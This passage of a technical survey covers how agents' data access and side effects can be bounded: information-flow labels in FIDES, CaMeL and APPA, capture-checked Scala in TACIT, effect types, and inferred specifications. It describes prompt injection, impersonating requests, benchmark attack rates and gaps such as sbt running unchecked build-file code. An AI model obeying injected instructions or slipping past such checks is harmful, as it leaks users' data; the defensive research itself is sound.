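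3. For any two runs, the specification of compute supplies a third with the secret of run 1 and the value that run 2 has at o. All three have the same value at y, so the third run and run 2 also have the same sum in r.

The generalized rule adds step 2 because its frame is a relation between runs. Gospodinov and colleagues checked with Isabelle, a proof assistant, that the logic is sound. But a proof about the program needs a specification for each procedure it calls. If `compute` is a call to a language model, nobody can yet prove a useful specification for it.

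### Labels on an agent's data

Developers who want some of this protection for agents put it in the software around the model. *Information-flow control* labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before a tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES.

A confidentiality label in FIDES can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources, the result gets the intersection of the two sets. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Integrity labels are a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in something it will read, such as an email. Here is how the confidentiality label changes when an agent writes a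 report from two files:

| Action | Who may read the agent's context afterwards | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | everyone | |
| Read sales.csv | Ada, Ben, Cleo | |
| Read salaries.csv | Ada, Ben | |
| Send the report to Ben | Ada, Ben | allowed |
| Send the report to Cleo | Ada, Ben | refused |

The agent is not allowed to send the report to Cleo even if it contains nothing about salaries. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace which inputs affected a model's output, so the tracker has to assume that all of them did. Label tracking is therefore too strict in the same way as a read list, but unlike a read list, it controls where the data goes.

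FIDES's rule for tools also depends on footprints. It combines the labels of the call, its arguments and everything the tool may read, and applies the combined label to the tool's result and everything the tool may write. If the tool's declared read footprint omits a confidential table, the tool can return data from that table with a label that lets anyone see it. Before a call that sends data out, FIDES checks that every recipient is permitted to read the data. Before other consequential calls, it checks that the agent's decision is based only on trusted data.

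Reading one confidential or untrusted document can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES can avoid this by storing the document in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. A separate model with no tools can summarize the contents into another variable. CaMeL, another system from 2025, also separates planning from data. *SPA* (2026) describes CaMeL's labels as capabilities, which record where a value came from and who may receive it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A FIDES agent, however, may open a variable and accept the stricter label for the rest of the task.

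FIDES enforces *explicit secrecy*, under which a given sequence of tool calls must have the same public effects whatever the secret data is. Costa and colleagues settle for this instead of noninterference, which they point out would essentially mean refusing every tool that may write to public state once the agent has called one that may read a secret. Under explicit secrecy, an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent chooses to make. Suppose an agent reads a medical file and then opens a clinic's public web page only if the diagnosis is positive. The request contains no confidential text, but someone reading the site's visitor log could infer the diagnosis.

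The timing of the check matters too. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, consider a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer in a single call. Before the call the agent has read nothing confidential, so a check of its current label passes, and the email has been sent by the time the tool returns. APPA uses the tool's declaration to work out what the label would be after the call, and checks whether the lawyer may receive data with that label. It also checks the data the tool returns before the model receives it. Only the check before the call can stop the email, and it depends on an accurate declaration.

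### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. They paired each task with every attack in the same setting, and treated a data field as untrusted if any attack used it. The attack succeeded in 152 of these pairings when nothing checked the calls of an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand.

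Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. Adding the checks reduced this to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. Some of the remaining failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. With o1, a better model, the advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

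Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, cite losses of up to 30% for FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo but consider the comparison uneven. The defended agent has to finish without human help, while the undefended agent is scored as if a person approved any number of risky actions. They therefore count the approvals an agent would need. Basic label checks reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks.

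These results mainly concern prompt injection, and FIDES hid data in the tests only because of the data's integrity label. The benchmark is also dated. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, obeyed none of the injected instructions in 160 undefended office runs. They tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 company tasks, many of which involve confidential files. They ran each task five times with each of three models, under an ordinary prompt and under one that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data.

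| Benchmark | Protection | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | none | 648 of 720 | 235 |
| AgentThreatBench | APPA | 510 of 720 | 0 |
| Bench-Corp | open policy | 546 of 600 | 197 |
| Bench-Corp | APPA | 535 of 600 | 0 |

The small loss of completed tasks on Bench-Corp is weak evidence, because Kravchenko and colleagues designed the benchmark alongside APPA. On AgentThreatBench, which others wrote, the completion rate fell from 90% to 71%, though part of the drop comes from a scorer that rejects correct answers without an exact phrase. When APPA refuses a call, it can offer the agent approved ways to proceed, such as asking an authority or removing confidential details. Another Bench-Corp test suggests that many completed tasks depend on these offers. Without them, Luna's completion rate fell from 88% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded.

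### Who rules on exceptions?

In one Bench-Corp task, the agent must find a new employee's onboarding buddy in a confidential personnel file and email the name to the onboarding team, without including any other personal information. No agent can do this and satisfy noninterference, because a different name in the file has to produce a different email. The task requires *declassification*, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as a controlled exception that permits a specified release of sensitive information.

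Better system design reduces the need for exceptions but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated, without running a language model, how labels spread when five agents share a task of 20 tool calls. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data, sending all messages through a central agent raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. But labels also spread over direct links, and the simulation had no way to remove them.

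A person or program therefore has to decide what may leave. FIDES can restrict the separate model to a yes-or-no answer, and a policy may accept the release of that one bit, but 20 such answers are enough to pick out one record among a million. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives the decision to a separate model call, which releases an output only if its meaning is unrelated to the protected records. The paper reports very low leakage but acknowledges that the model's errors could leak data. The rule would also block the onboarding email, because the buddy's name comes from a protected record. *GIF* (2026) estimates which labelled words influenced an output before a model allows or denies it, so a private detail can pass if the request needs it. Kolluri and colleagues leave declassification out of their agent and ask a person to approve individual calls, because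 whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

APPA has three kinds of exception. An *authority ruling* approves one exact call, with its recipient and content fixed. The ruling doesn't change the agent's label and cannot be reused. The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the operator limits in advance what it can approve. A *sanitizer* is a registered program that produces a cleaned copy with a less restrictive label, such as the personnel file with private details removed. A *cast* assigns a label to data from a tool that has none, up to a limit the operator has set. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an injected instruction cannot forge a ruling or widen an authority's powers.

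Kravchenko and colleagues call the result an "authorized-and-audited release guarantee" and say it isn't noninterference in general. The guarantee depends on correct sanitizers and accurate tool declarations, and a model acting as an authority can still approve the wrong email. APPA can also send a temporary copy of the agent to read an untrusted page and return only values of a fixed form, such as a ticket number. This limits how much can come back, but a manipulated copy can still return the wrong number. The paper leaves approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve, to future work.

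### Sources and destinations

A task specification therefore has to state which sources the agent may read and where the content of each may go. The list of sources is necessary even if a tracker controls every outgoing call, because reading can itself disclose content. When an agent opens a file of passwords, the passwords are usually sent to the company that hosts the model. Costa and colleagues assume that no adversary can observe this traffic, but the person who set the task may not want to rely on that. The limits on destinations have to apply to the content and not just to the file, so that a summary of a salary file has the same limits as the file.

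The specification should state what information each exception covers, who may receive it, and who can approve other exceptions. For the onboarding task, it could allow the agent to read that employee's file and require the contents to stay within the personnel department, except that the agent may send the buddy's name to the onboarding team's address. A person or a sanitizer can check an email against those terms. If the instruction is only to avoid sharing anything sensitive, the agent has to decide what counts as sensitive while it writes the email.

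## Can a type system carry the footprint?

A type checker can take part of that decision away from the agent, because it examines code before the code runs. Ordinary types describe only the values a procedure takes and returns. Since the 1980s, language designers have extended types to cover what a procedure may read, write or send, which makes the footprint part of the procedure's type and lets a compiler check it routinely.

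### Effects and regions

The basic design comes from Lucassen's *Types and Effects* (1987) and a paper he published with David Gifford the following year. It gives every expression both a type and an effect. The effect is a set of entries such as "read r" or "write r", where r is a region, a group of memory locations.

Lucassen considered and rejected three simpler ways to name the memory. Addresses are usually unknown until the program runs. Variable names don't work because a recursive procedure creates a new instance of each variable at every call, and a location can pass from one variable to another. Data types would require the compiler to prove that two types never share memory, which it can't do if a program implements its tables as arrays. Regions avoid these problems because the programmer chooses a region when allocating a location, and the choice stays in the location's type.

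Take a procedure that adds 1 to a counter c, where c is an integer location in region r:

    inc(c)  { c := get(c) + 1 }

The checker works from the inside outwards ("unit" is the type of a result that carries no information):

| Expression | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| c | location of an integer in r | none |
| get(c) | integer | read r |
| get(c) + 1 | integer | read r |
| c := get(c) + 1 | unit | read r, write r |
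| inc | location in r → unit, with latent effect {read r, write r} | none |

The last line has no effect because mentioning a procedure doesn't run it. The body's effect becomes the *latent effect* in the procedure's type and takes place at each call. So a caller with another counter in a separate region s can conclude that inc doesn't change that counter. The caller can't conclude the same about a second counter in r, because the type doesn't show which location in r the procedure changes. A latent effect works like a modifies clause whose entries are regions.

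A procedure's effects include those of the procedures it calls. If a procedure calls inc(c) and then reads from region s, its latent effect is {read r, write r, read s}. For a conditional, the checker takes the union of both branches' effects. It can drop an effect only if code outside the procedure can't observe it, as when the procedure allocates a scratch location, uses it and doesn't return it or store it anywhere that outlives the call.

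Some procedures have no fixed effect. For example, map(f, list) applies f to every element of a list, so its effect depends on f. Lucassen's solution is *effect polymorphism*, in which the type contains a variable e for an unknown effect:

    map : for every effect e,  (a → b with effect e), list of a  →  list of b, with effect e

Leaving aside the effect of reading the list itself, map may read and write r when its argument is inc, and has no effects when its argument has none. The checker doesn't need to know in advance which function a program will pass, whereas the older analyses that Lucassen surveyed needed a complete call graph.

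Programmers have been slow to adopt effect systems. According to *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* (2025), the obstacle is that a function's effect must include the effects of everything it may call, directly or indirectly. In *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller blame verbosity, especially in polymorphic types like the one for map. At the time, the only effect system they knew of in a widely used industrial language was Java's checked exceptions.

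### Frame conditions from uniqueness types

A type system can also produce a footprint without a list of effects. Under *uniqueness types*, a mutable value has only one live reference at a time, so only a procedure that receives the reference can change the value. *Uniqueness is Separation*, a 2023 workshop paper, works out the consequences for Cogent, a language that compiles to C. Cogent's typing relation gives each value a heap footprint, the set of pointers that a program can reach from it. The two halves of a pair must have disjoint footprints, and the pair's footprint is their union.

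Suppose a function receives a value with footprint p and returns one with footprint p′. Three conditions then hold for every pointer ℓ:

    leak freedom        if ℓ ∈ p and ℓ ∉ p′,   ℓ is unallocated afterwards
    fresh allocation    if ℓ ∉ p and ℓ ∈ p′,   ℓ was unallocated before
    inertia             if ℓ ∉ p and ℓ ∉ p′,   ℓ keeps its value

A function that receives a list in cells 1 and 2 and returns one in cells 2 and 3 has therefore freed cell 1, taken cell 3 from free memory and left cell 4 unchanged. Inertia is the kind of frame condition that a modifies clause supplies, and fresh allocation is Kassios's swinging pivots requirement. The paper also expresses all three conditions as one separation logic triple, with the cells in p as the precondition and the cells in p′ as the postcondition, and sketches a proof that uses the frame rule.

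The types guarantee these conditions only for code written in Cogent. If a Cogent program calls a C function, someone has to prove the conditions for that function by hand. Simple uniqueness types also forbid passing a procedure both an array and a reference to one of its elements, even if the procedure only reads them.

### Handlers decide what an operation does

Regions and heap footprints cover memory, but an agent also sends emails and edits files. *Algebraic effects* let a programmer declare operations such as send(to, text) and leave their behaviour to a separate *handler*. When the program performs send, it pauses, and the handler receives the arguments and the rest of the program, which it can resume with a result. An exception is a special case where the handler never resumes the program. Gordon Plotkin and Matija Pretnar formalized these handlers, and research languages such as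 Koka have built on them.

The same agent program can therefore run under different handlers:

| Handler | What happens at send(to, text) | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Live | It delivers the message and resumes the program with the server's reply | network |
| Simulation | It adds the message to a list in memory and resumes with "sent" | memory only |
| Approval | It asks a person, then either performs send itself or ends the program | asking, send |

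The approval handler passes an approved message to the next handler outside it, which may be the live one or the simulation. The types track this because each handler removes the operations it handles and adds its own effects. Lee, Starup and colleagues (2025) give an example in Flix, a language with an effect system, where a function takes an argument with effect ef, handles division by zero and has the effect ef − {DivByZero}. In the same way, if an agent's program type-checks with no network effect under the simulation handler, the trial run cannot send anything.

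The trial run may still differ from the real one. The simulation always returns "sent", but a real server might reject the message, and the program might then run code that the trial never reached. A handler intercepts only declared operations, so the language must also prevent code from reaching the network any other way.

An effect in a type can also be read as a list of what the calling code must provide. Brachthäuser, Schuster and Ostermann (2020) take this view in Effekt, another language with handlers. The program can therefore represent what the calling code provides as a value and pass it around.

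### Capabilities in Scala types

A *capability* is a value, such as a file handle or a network connection, that gives its holder the authority to do something. Code without the file-system capability can't access files, provided the language offers no other way to access them. However, a function can hold a hidden capability, because it may have captured the value from the code around its definition.

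Scala 3, a language that runs mainly on the Java platform, has an experimental feature called *capture checking* that makes this visible. The type of a value includes a *capture set*, an upper bound on the capabilities it may hold. Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025), in *What's in the Box*, use a function that prints a greeting. Its type is String ->{console} Unit, so it may use the console and nothing else. A type with an empty capture set is *pure*. If run accepts only functions of type ->{net} Unit, the compiler rejects this call:

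    run(() => net.send(fs.read("secret")))      // error: fs is not in {net}

A capture set also covers indirect authority. If a logger holds a file f and the console, anything that holds the logger counts as holding a capability derived from both. The notation is lighter than explicit effect variables because the ordinary Scala type A => B already means a function that may capture anything, so the signature of map doesn't change. Xu and colleagues migrated Scala's collections library by changing less than 5% of its roughly 30,000 lines.

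Until recently, capture sets could name individual capabilities but not kinds of capability, so they could not express "anything except the network". *Classifying Capabilities* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds tags called classifiers, which form a tree. The set `any.except[C]` permits every capability except those under `C`, and `x.only[C]` selects the part of `x` under `C`. Scala's `Future` type, which may run a task on any thread, can now exclude tasks that capture something tied to one thread.

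Classifiers can also limit the use of a single object. One of their examples is a function that runs a caller's code inside a database transaction. Its type lets the code use that transaction and commit others, but not commit that transaction or roll it back. In another example, each database table has a classifier, and the checker can infer that a procedure limited to the user table doesn't touch the transaction table. Pham and colleagues reproduced all 59 cases from an earlier collection of such exclusions in real software, and checked their safety proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

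Unlike a change axiom, an exclusion can remain valid when someone adds a new procedure. The checker assumes that any classifier may gain new branches in code it hasn't checked. An agent whose type excludes everything under Network can't use a network tool added next month, provided the tool's author gives it that classifier. A drawback of the tree is that a capability can't belong to two sibling branches, such as "readable" and "serializable".

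### An agent that writes typed code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies capture checking to agents in a system called TACIT. The agent writes a short Scala program instead of calling tools one at a time, and TACIT runs the program only if it passes the compiler's checks. Existing agents can connect without modification because TACIT works as an ordinary tool server from their side.

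The programs must use a restricted "safe mode" of Scala, which bans features that could make the compiler lose track of a capability, such as unchecked type casts and reflection. A library is the only way to reach files, processes and the network. To use files, the program names a directory and supplies a block of code:

    requestFileSystem("reports") { fs => ... }

The capability fs exists only inside the block. If the program tries to return a function that still holds fs, the compiler rejects it.

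A wrapper called Classified further protects the contents of confidential files. The program can transform wrapped contents only with a pure function, which can't print, write or send anything. The agent can pass wrapped text to a separate trusted model for a summary, but the summary comes back wrapped. If the program prints it, the user sees the text and the agent sees only asterisks. Because the model that runs the agent never receives the confidential text, the system doesn't have to preserve a label on that text through the model's context.

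The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the runtime that executes the code and the trusted model. Odersky and colleagues treat everything else as potentially hostile, including the agent's main model and the text it reads. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs a further proof. Library authors can exempt a module from safe mode by marking it as safe, which makes them responsible for it. The guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers or leaks through timing, as when a function runs longer for one secret than for another.

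For the main safety test, Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a directory of secrets. They combined 12 user tasks with 10 injected attacks, and added 11 malicious requests from the user, in six of which the user impersonated someone with authority. The table gives the number of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Threat | With Classified | Without it |
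|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injected attack | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious request | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injected attack | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious request | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The agents remained useful with the wrapper. Sonnet passed the correctness checks in 99.2% of the user-task trials, compared with 83.3% without it, and MiniMax passed in 90.0%, compared with 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper is partly an artifact, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user. The test is small, and they designed it themselves. For Sonnet, the measured difference in safety comes from two requests. The stronger argument for the types is that the result shouldn't depend on the model, though a few hundred trials can only illustrate this.

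They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. The benchmark recorded one successful attack in 1,926 trials, and even that was doubtful because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's. The comparison has no undefended runs, so it doesn't show how many attacks the types stopped. Odersky and colleagues describe the completion rates as comparable to those of CaMeL, but the rates vary widely. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

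Odersky and colleagues also tested whether writing typed programs makes agents worse at their work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. The researchers attribute the gain to the structured results and the compiler's error messages. At most 8% of the programs in these tests needed another attempt after a compilation error. On the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without. The shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer-service domain needed a few hundred more.

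### Single files, shell commands and remote services

A capture set can distinguish two file handles that have different names in the program, but not files whose names the program computes at run time. In TACIT, a program that requests the reports directory may write to any file in it, so a program that overwrites q2.csv passes the type check even if the task concerns only q3.csv. The library rejects paths outside the requested directory, but only at run time. The directory's name is also an ordinary string in the agent's program, so the type doesn't limit which directory the agent can request.

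A person can set a tighter limit by preparing the capabilities in advance. In one scenario, Odersky and colleagues give an agent that compares contracts an environment with two entries, a document database to read and a single output file to write. This is close to a footprint for the task, and a person can review it before the agent starts. It works because both resources are known beforehand. In the airline tests, the procedure cancelReservation accepts any reservation number as a string, so its type can't confine the agent to the customer's own booking. The procedure would have to check that the booking belongs to the customer when it runs.

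Shell commands are a larger gap. TACIT lets an operator list the commands an agent may run, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the type guarantee ends once an external process starts. They recommend allowing only specific safe commands, and combining TACIT with a sandbox where security is critical. One of their examples is sbt, the Scala build tool. But sbt executes code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files can have sbt run code that no type checker has approved. This matters especially for coding agents. The SWE-bench test gave the agent shell operations, so its score doesn't show how well an agent would work within the type guarantees.

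Type systems have a similar limit with remote services. The library can restrict a program to one host, and a developer can write a typed procedure for each request the service accepts. The compiler then checks that the agent calls the procedure correctly, but it can't check that the procedure's declared effects match what the service does. If a request to reserve a room also cancels another booking, the type doesn't show the cancellation.

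## Can a footprint be inferred instead of written?

Every method so far needs somebody to write the footprint down, as a modifies clause, a precondition, an effect in a type or a tool's declaration. Few large programs come with any of these. In *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (published in 2009 and extended in 2011), Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues describe their frustration with SpaceInvader, their earlier tool for checking how C programs use pointers. They had to study a program for days or weeks and write preconditions for it before the tool could analyse it, so they found a way to infer the preconditions from the code instead. In separation logic the precondition is also the footprint, so this method infers the footprint too.

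### Finding what is missing and what is left over

Abduction is the inference of a hypothesis that would explain something. Suppose that a program is about to call a procedure. Let A describe the memory the analysis knows about at that point, and let G be the procedure's precondition. *Bi-abduction* looks for two further assertions, M and F, such that

    A * M  ⊢  G * F

where ⊢ means that the left side implies the right. M is the *anti-frame*, the memory that the call needs and A lacks. F is the frame, the memory in A that the call doesn't need.

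An example from Calcagno and colleagues uses a procedure merge(x, y), which merges two linked lists into one. Its specification is {list(x) * list(y)} merge(x, y) {list(x)}. The procedure to be analysed has no specification yet:

    procedure q(y)
    { x := new node;  z := new node;  merge(x, y);  merge(x, z);  return x }

Both new nodes have a nil pointer, so each is a list of length 1. At the first call to merge, the analysis has to solve

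    x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil * M  ⊢  list(x) * list(y) * F

The node at x supplies list(x), but nothing on the left supplies list(y), so M is list(y). The call doesn't need the node at z, so F is z ↦ nil. The whole analysis goes as follows:

| Command | Known before | Missing (M) | Left over (F) | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| create x and z | emp | nothing | nothing | x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil |
| merge(x, y) | x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil | list(y) | z ↦ nil | list(x) * z ↦ nil |
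| merge(x, z) | list(x) * z ↦ nil | nothing | nothing | list(x) |

The analysis starts by assuming q needs no memory. When it finds that list(y) is missing, it adds list(y) to q's precondition and continues as if the list had been there from the start. The result is {list(y)} q(y) {list(ret)}, where ret is the value q returns. The node at z doesn't appear in the precondition because q creates it.

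*Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) gives the step as a single rule:

    from    {P1} C1 {Q1},   Q1 * M ⊢ P2 * F,   {P2} C2 {Q2}
    infer   {P1 * M}  C1; C2  {Q2 * F}

This follows from using the frame rule twice, once to carry M past C1 and once to carry F past C2. (The frame rule's side condition on variables still applies.)

Missing parts accumulate in the same way when one procedure calls another. Suppose a procedure runs u := q(a) and then v := q(b). The first call lacks list(a), and the second lacks list(b) and leaves list(u) over. The analysis therefore infers the precondition list(a) * list(b), using only q's specification, not its body. It analyses each procedure before the procedures that call it. In a mail server that Calcagno and colleagues analysed, one procedure frees a list whose elements each hold a smaller list, and calls another procedure to free each smaller list. The specification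 inferred for the second procedure doesn't mention the outer list.

The analysis can work on program fragments. *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (2025) describes this ability as unique to bi-abduction among the principles behind such analyses.

### Where the analysis guesses

On a loop that frees a list one node at a time, the analysis would never finish, because each pass reveals one more missing cell. After finding two linked cells, it therefore generalizes the precondition to a list of any length. This could in principle be wrong, since a procedure could work on lists of two nodes and crash on lists of five, though Calcagno and colleagues consider that unusual. A second analysis then starts from the generalized precondition and discards it if the procedure might still misuse a pointer.

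The analysis also compromises on aliases. Suppose it has established x ↦ 3 and a call needs y ↦ 3. Either the cell at y is missing, or y is the same address as x and nothing is missing. The algorithm covers only the first case, because comparing every pair of pointers would produce enormous formulas. The resulting specification is true, but it doesn't apply when x and y are the same, so it gives no footprint for those calls.

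Inferred preconditions can be more exact than handwritten ones. For a driver that controls Firewire devices, Calcagno and colleagues report that a person writing the precondition would normally require certain lower-level drivers to be in memory. Their tool, Abductor, inferred that the driver uses them only for some parameter values. It produced usable specifications for all 121 procedures, but one precondition was so narrow that it excluded many paths through the code.

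Abductor analyzed the Linux kernel, about 3 million lines of compiled code, in 2 hours and 40 minutes on one processor core. It found at least one specification with a satisfiable precondition for 86,268 of the 143,768 procedures, or 60%. Across the 13 large programs in the study, the share ranged from about 40% to 68%. A procedure counts toward these figures even if its precondition excludes most of its paths.

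### Infer at Facebook

Bi-abduction became the basis of Infer, a tool that Facebook acquired with the startup Monoidics in 2013 and released as open source in 2015. Infer analyses each code change when a developer submits it for review. This takes only 15 to 20 minutes on average for code bases with tens of millions of lines, because Infer doesn't need to process the whole code base again.

The timing of the reports strongly affected whether developers fixed the issues. At first Infer ran overnight, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to developers, who fixed almost none. When Infer began posting results from the same analysis as comments during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues. Facebook gave a recent rate of around 80% when it announced the open-source release. By 2019, developers had resolved more than 100,000 issues that Infer had flagged, including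 some from analyses that don't use bi-abduction.

A fix rate shows that developers found the reports worth acting on. It is weak evidence that the footprints behind those reports are correct, because a developer who fixes a null pointer error has checked one path and has no reason to check the rest of the procedure's specification.

Infer's developers later turned from proving that code is safe to reporting only errors that can really happen. A Hoare triple covers every outcome but may also allow outcomes that never occur, which leads to false alarms. Incorrectness logic reverses the requirement:

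    Hoare triple          every final state reached from P satisfies Q
    incorrectness triple  every state satisfying Q is reachable from some state in P

Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, combined incorrectness logic with separation logic and bi-abduction in a tool called Pulse-X. It found 41 bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, of which 15 were previously unknown. To limit false alarms, the tool reports manifest errors but not latent ones. If a procedure writes through a null pointer only when n is positive, the error is latent. It becomes manifest if a caller passes n = 1 and nothing else can prevent the error. Raad (2024), in *Under-approximation for Scalable Bug Detection*, describes Pulse-X as comparable to Infer in performance, with a higher fix rate in certain cases. According to Infer's *Pulse* documentation,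 the related Pulse analysis is expected to gradually replace the original bi-abduction.

This change makes the inferred specifications less useful as frame conditions. An incorrectness triple may describe only some of a procedure's runs. If a procedure deletes a file on one rare branch, a triple that leaves out that branch is still true and is enough for the tool to report a bug elsewhere in the procedure. To know that the file is safe, a caller needs a specification that covers every branch.

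### When the code is hidden

Neither kind of analysis can infer the footprint of a procedure whose code it doesn't have, so it must assume something about what calls to that procedure do. In the 2011 experiments, Calcagno and colleagues assumed that an unknown library procedure may return any value but has no side effects. They thought this was often sound for checking pointers, and they hadn't had time to write specifications for all the C libraries. Pulse assumes that an unknown procedure may change anything reachable from its arguments, and applies something like the havoc command to that memory. If a program allocates a cell and passes it to an unknown procedure, Pulse discards the fact that the cell is allocated, because the procedure may have freed it. Pulse may therefore miss a memory leak.

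Suppose that a program calls reserve("room 4"), which sends a request to a booking service.

| Assumption about the call | Inferred write footprint |
|---|---|
| It has no side effects | empty |
| It may change anything reachable from its arguments | the memory that holds the text "room 4" |
| It may change anything | all state |

The first two footprints omit the booking, which is the purpose of the call. The third assumption, JML's default, is safe but doesn't help the caller. Hidden calls are a minority in most programs but make up most of an agent's actions, so an inferred footprint for the agent would depend mainly on the assumption made about them. Pulse's summary of each procedure does at least list the calls it skipped, so readers can see where the inferred footprint rests on an assumption.

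### Specifications from a language model

A language model can propose a specification from the code and its comments, including facts about purpose that the code alone doesn't reveal. Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026), in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, built a system called Spec-Agent that does this for large C++ libraries. It handles one function at a time:

1. It chooses a logic for the specification. A function with a loop needs quantifiers such as "for every element", and one that uses the heap needs separation logic. Spec-Agent detects heap use by running the function's existing tests.
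2. A language model writes a precondition and a postcondition from the source code and comments, without seeing the tests.
3. Spec-Agent turns them into checks that run with the function. For P * Q, it records which addresses each side uses and checks that the two sets are disjoint.
4. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of inputs, looks for one that violates the checks. If it finds one, the model receives that input and tries again.

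Suresh and colleagues tested the system on 651 functions from BDE, a library of basic components, and 508 from BlazingMQ, a message-queue system. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which had the same tests and fuzzing programs. They counted a specification as valid if no test violated it, and a valid specification as trivial if it reduced to "true", which rules out nothing.

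| Library | System and model | Valid | Failed to compile | Trivial, among valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDE | Spec-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 85.9% | 14.1% | 5.8% |
| BDE | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 81.5% | 13.8% | 17.3% |
| BlazingMQ | Spec-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 77.7% | 22.3% | 16.9% |
| BlazingMQ | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 66.7% | 31.1% | 11.9% |

With this model, Spec-Agent cost $4 on BDE, compared with $41 for Claude Code. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 100 specifications from each library and found no incorrect ones. The fuzzer was more useful on BlazingMQ, where it rejected 8% of the candidates that had already passed the project's own tests, than on BDE, where it rejected 0.4%.

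Few of the valid specifications concern memory, however. With another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 65 of 554 specifications for BDE and 30 of 389 for BlazingMQ used separation logic. Spec-Agent also had trouble finding the most informative specification for functions that needed both quantifiers and separation logic. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that some specifications describe only part of a function's behaviour.

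A more basic problem is that a specification can pass every test in Spec-Agent without bounding what the function touches. The checks run in the real program, so a write to something the precondition doesn't mention still succeeds, as the agent's stray write to q2.csv did, and no check fails. In one published example, a function that prints a value to an existing output stream has the precondition "true". In separation logic proper, the precondition would have to mention the stream.

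### Learning what an agent's tools do

The code of an agent's tools is often unavailable, but their names, documentation and past results usually aren't. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to turn this evidence into a short contract for each tool. The contract lists what the tool requires, what it produces, a risk label and, optionally, a cost. A tool that updates a calendar, for example, might require an event identifier, produce an updated event and be labelled "high risk". A further step maps the model's wording to a fixed list of terms and marks any wording it can't map as invalid.

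Babu and Iyer tested the method on 100 synthetic tools whose correct contracts they already had. The table gives averages over several models. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a contract includes wrong entries or omits correct ones.

| Evidence | Requirements, F1 | Effects, F1 | Correct risk label | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
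| The same plus input and output formats | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
| The same plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |

More documentation made the inferred requirements almost perfect but the inferred effects worse. One reason is that documentation usually describes what a person would see. Several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one specific event. Traces, which record the state before and after a call, supplied that detail. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 on effects and got 77% of whole contracts right.

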